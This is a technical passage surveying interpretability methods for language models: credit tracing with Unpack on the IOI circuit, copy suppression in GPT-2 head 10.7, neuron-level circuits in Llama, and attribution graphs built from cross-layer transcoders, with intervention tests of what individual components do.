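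Unpack starts with each component's direct contribution to the right answer's logit and divides it backwards in two stages. It first divides a head's credit among the positions the head reads from, or an MLP block's credit among its neurons. It then divides each share among the earlier components that caused that position or neuron to be selected, in proportion to their contributions. The full version also follows credit through queries and values. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. It requires no gradients or patched runs.

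The result is a list of routes with a label for each step. One of the strongest routes into head 8.6 begins at the second "John", passes through the first MLP block, and enters 8.6's value at the final "to". The route shows what connects the block and the head, which separate high scores for each would not.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat checked whether Unpack found the connections that Wang and colleagues had described in the IOI circuit. For each receiving head, they ranked the earlier heads by their credit through the expected input:

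| Connection | Input | How often it was found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition → name mover | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token → S-inhibition | Value | 95% | 1 |
| Induction → S-inhibition | Value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token → induction | Key | 98% | 3 |

A connection counted as found if at least one head of the expected class was among the 100 strongest earlier components. The ranking left out heads in the first layer, so head 3.0 was the only duplicate-token head it could include. It also used only the input that Wang and colleagues had named. When the researchers combined all three inputs, the median ranks were still between 2 and 4, so the result doesn't depend much on knowing which input to check. But the method is designed to give each input a third of a head's credit, so it can't show which input matters most.

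In a further test, Unpack traced the logit difference in favor of "John". The first mention of "John" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the last name received 23.9% of the credit for its own score. The second "John" therefore loses most of the credit it would normally get, as expected if that position triggers the suppression of "John". A single score for the word "John" would not show this difference between the two mentions.

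All these tests used IOI, where researchers already knew what to look for. Unpack also divides up the computation on one prompt without measuring what would happen if a component changed, so its routes are hypotheses about the mechanism that researchers still need to test with interventions.

### From a negative score to copy suppression

A component's score can fit several accounts of what the component does. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has a negative score on IOI. The head might lower the model's scores for all names, make the model less confident in general, or respond to "Mary" only because earlier heads have predicted that name.

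*Copy Suppression* proposes the last of these as a general rule. If earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, head 10.7 lowers that token's logit. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head attends back to that name and lowers its logit.

Under this hypothesis, the head's query should carry the current prediction, its key should identify the token at an earlier position, and its output should lower that token's score. The researchers could therefore test the attention part from the model's weights, without IOI prompts. They made queries from the directions that predict each token and keys from the tokens' early representations. If the head suppresses copying, the query for a predicted word should match the key for an earlier occurrence of the same word.

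*Copy Suppression* then applies this test to every head in GPT-2 Medium and reports that the two heads that stood out most were among that model's three most negative heads on IOI. This is stronger evidence than another explanation for the original score, because a test based on weights identified heads with negative scores in a different model. The paper also reports weaker copy suppression in some Pythia models.

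The rule accounts for 76.9% of head 10.7's impact in GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing summarize their paper in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, where they apply this figure to both negative name movers, but the paper's abstract gives it only for 10.7. They say that head 11.10 does the same thing to a lesser extent.

The rule also explains why the two heads can compensate for each other. When 10.7 weakens a prediction, 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the prediction more. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect passes through 11.10 in this way. The score for removing 10.7 alone therefore understates how much 10.7 directly suppresses the answer.

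The IOI score alone also couldn't show when the head would be useful. If earlier layers respond to "All's fair in love and" by predicting a second "love", copy suppression lowers that prediction and makes "war" more likely. A score based on "war" minus "love" would then be positive, even though the head is doing the same thing as in IOI. The sign depends on whether the suppressed word is the right answer. Over ordinary text, *Copy Suppression* reports that the head reduces naive copying and improves the model's calibration, meaning its probabilities better match how often it is right. A researcher who deleted the head because of its negative IOI score could therefore make the model worse on other text.

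### Circuits made of neurons

Head 10.7 is unusual because one rule explains most of what it does. Heads and MLP blocks often do many unrelated things, so a single description won't cover them. Researchers therefore look for smaller units. Many use features from sparse autoencoders, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can still be as small as circuits made of these features.

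In tests of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have", the size of the circuit depended greatly on where the MLP block was measured. Earlier comparisons had used the individual dimensions of the block's output, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. One likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the model tends to use individual neurons for separate purposes.

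The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the behavior. In this count, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two.

One advantage of neurons is that they are part of the original model. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, so a circuit of features also has to account for the approximation error. But a small circuit of neurons isn't necessarily one that people can understand. Results from four datasets built from simple templates also don't show that the same neurons matter in ordinary text, and Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits varied greatly between prompts of the same task.

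Arora, Wu and colleagues then tried to explain a whole circuit. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those from an earlier study that used learned features in another model. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those selected, and choosing the ones with clear descriptions makes the circuit look easier to interpret than it is.

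### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's neurons with learned features and mapped the connections between those features. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using features that are inactive most of the time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

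Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a more exact *local replacement model*. They add the difference between the real and reproduced MLP outputs as error terms, and fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original model. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

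Freezing these operations also makes the direct connections between features linear. An edge's weight is

edge weight = source feature's activation × strength of the connection

and the weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Suppose a feature that promotes "DAG" has an input of 5, with 4.5 from other features and 0.5 from an error term. The graph can trace the 4.5 further back, but not the 0.5, because error terms have outgoing edges and no incoming ones.

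The resulting *attribution graph* can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as "NDAG", the graph shows three main routes. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for the corresponding first letters, and these promote "DAG".

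Error terms can hide most of the mechanism. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malicious software, which it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, as RelP does, they also don't show why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show how an induction head came to attend to it. ACC++ does explain attention, but it stops at the MLP blocks.

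The features can also be more specific than a researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Grouping related features by hand can recover their shared role, but it also gives the researcher more freedom to fit an explanation to the graph.

### Testing a proposed role

A description based on the texts that activate a feature can be wrong even when it seems to fit them. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5. Plotting its activity across two-digit sums showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Either kind of feature would be active on 36 + 59, but only a feature for all sums ending in 5 would also be active on 37 + 58.

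An intervention can also test what the feature does. The graph for 36 + 59 suggested that one route handles the last digits while others estimate the size of the sum. If so, disrupting the features for a last digit should change the end of the answer but not its approximate size. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This result supports the idea that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size separately.

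The broader account passed both tests, but a more precise one, in which the model adds the remaining digit to itself, failed the second. It fits the 8 in the first test, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. When the features for the final 9 are reversed, it predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested their groups of neurons in a similar way, by multiplying their activations by a chosen number. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capital of a different state, as expected from the group's proposed role. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, so its proposed role has less support. They also scaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" group across 50 questions about different cities, and for most of them this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is better evidence that the neuron has a consistent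 role than changing the answer to the question they had used to label it.

How the answer changes matters more than whether it changes. The researchers could multiply each group by anything from −4 to 4, and a large enough disturbance might change many answers. A switch to another state's capital is more informative because the model still names a capital, which is the part of the task that the "Texas" neurons shouldn't control. Ameisen and colleagues also had some freedom in their tests, since they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They kept attention fixed, so their tests couldn't reveal effects that pass through changes in attention weights.

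They also tested predictions that combine many connections by comparing the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on a later feature with the effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide to which features affect each other. But when they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, the results were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly after that. A component's proposed role is therefore easier to confirm from its immediate effects than from a long chain of later ones.
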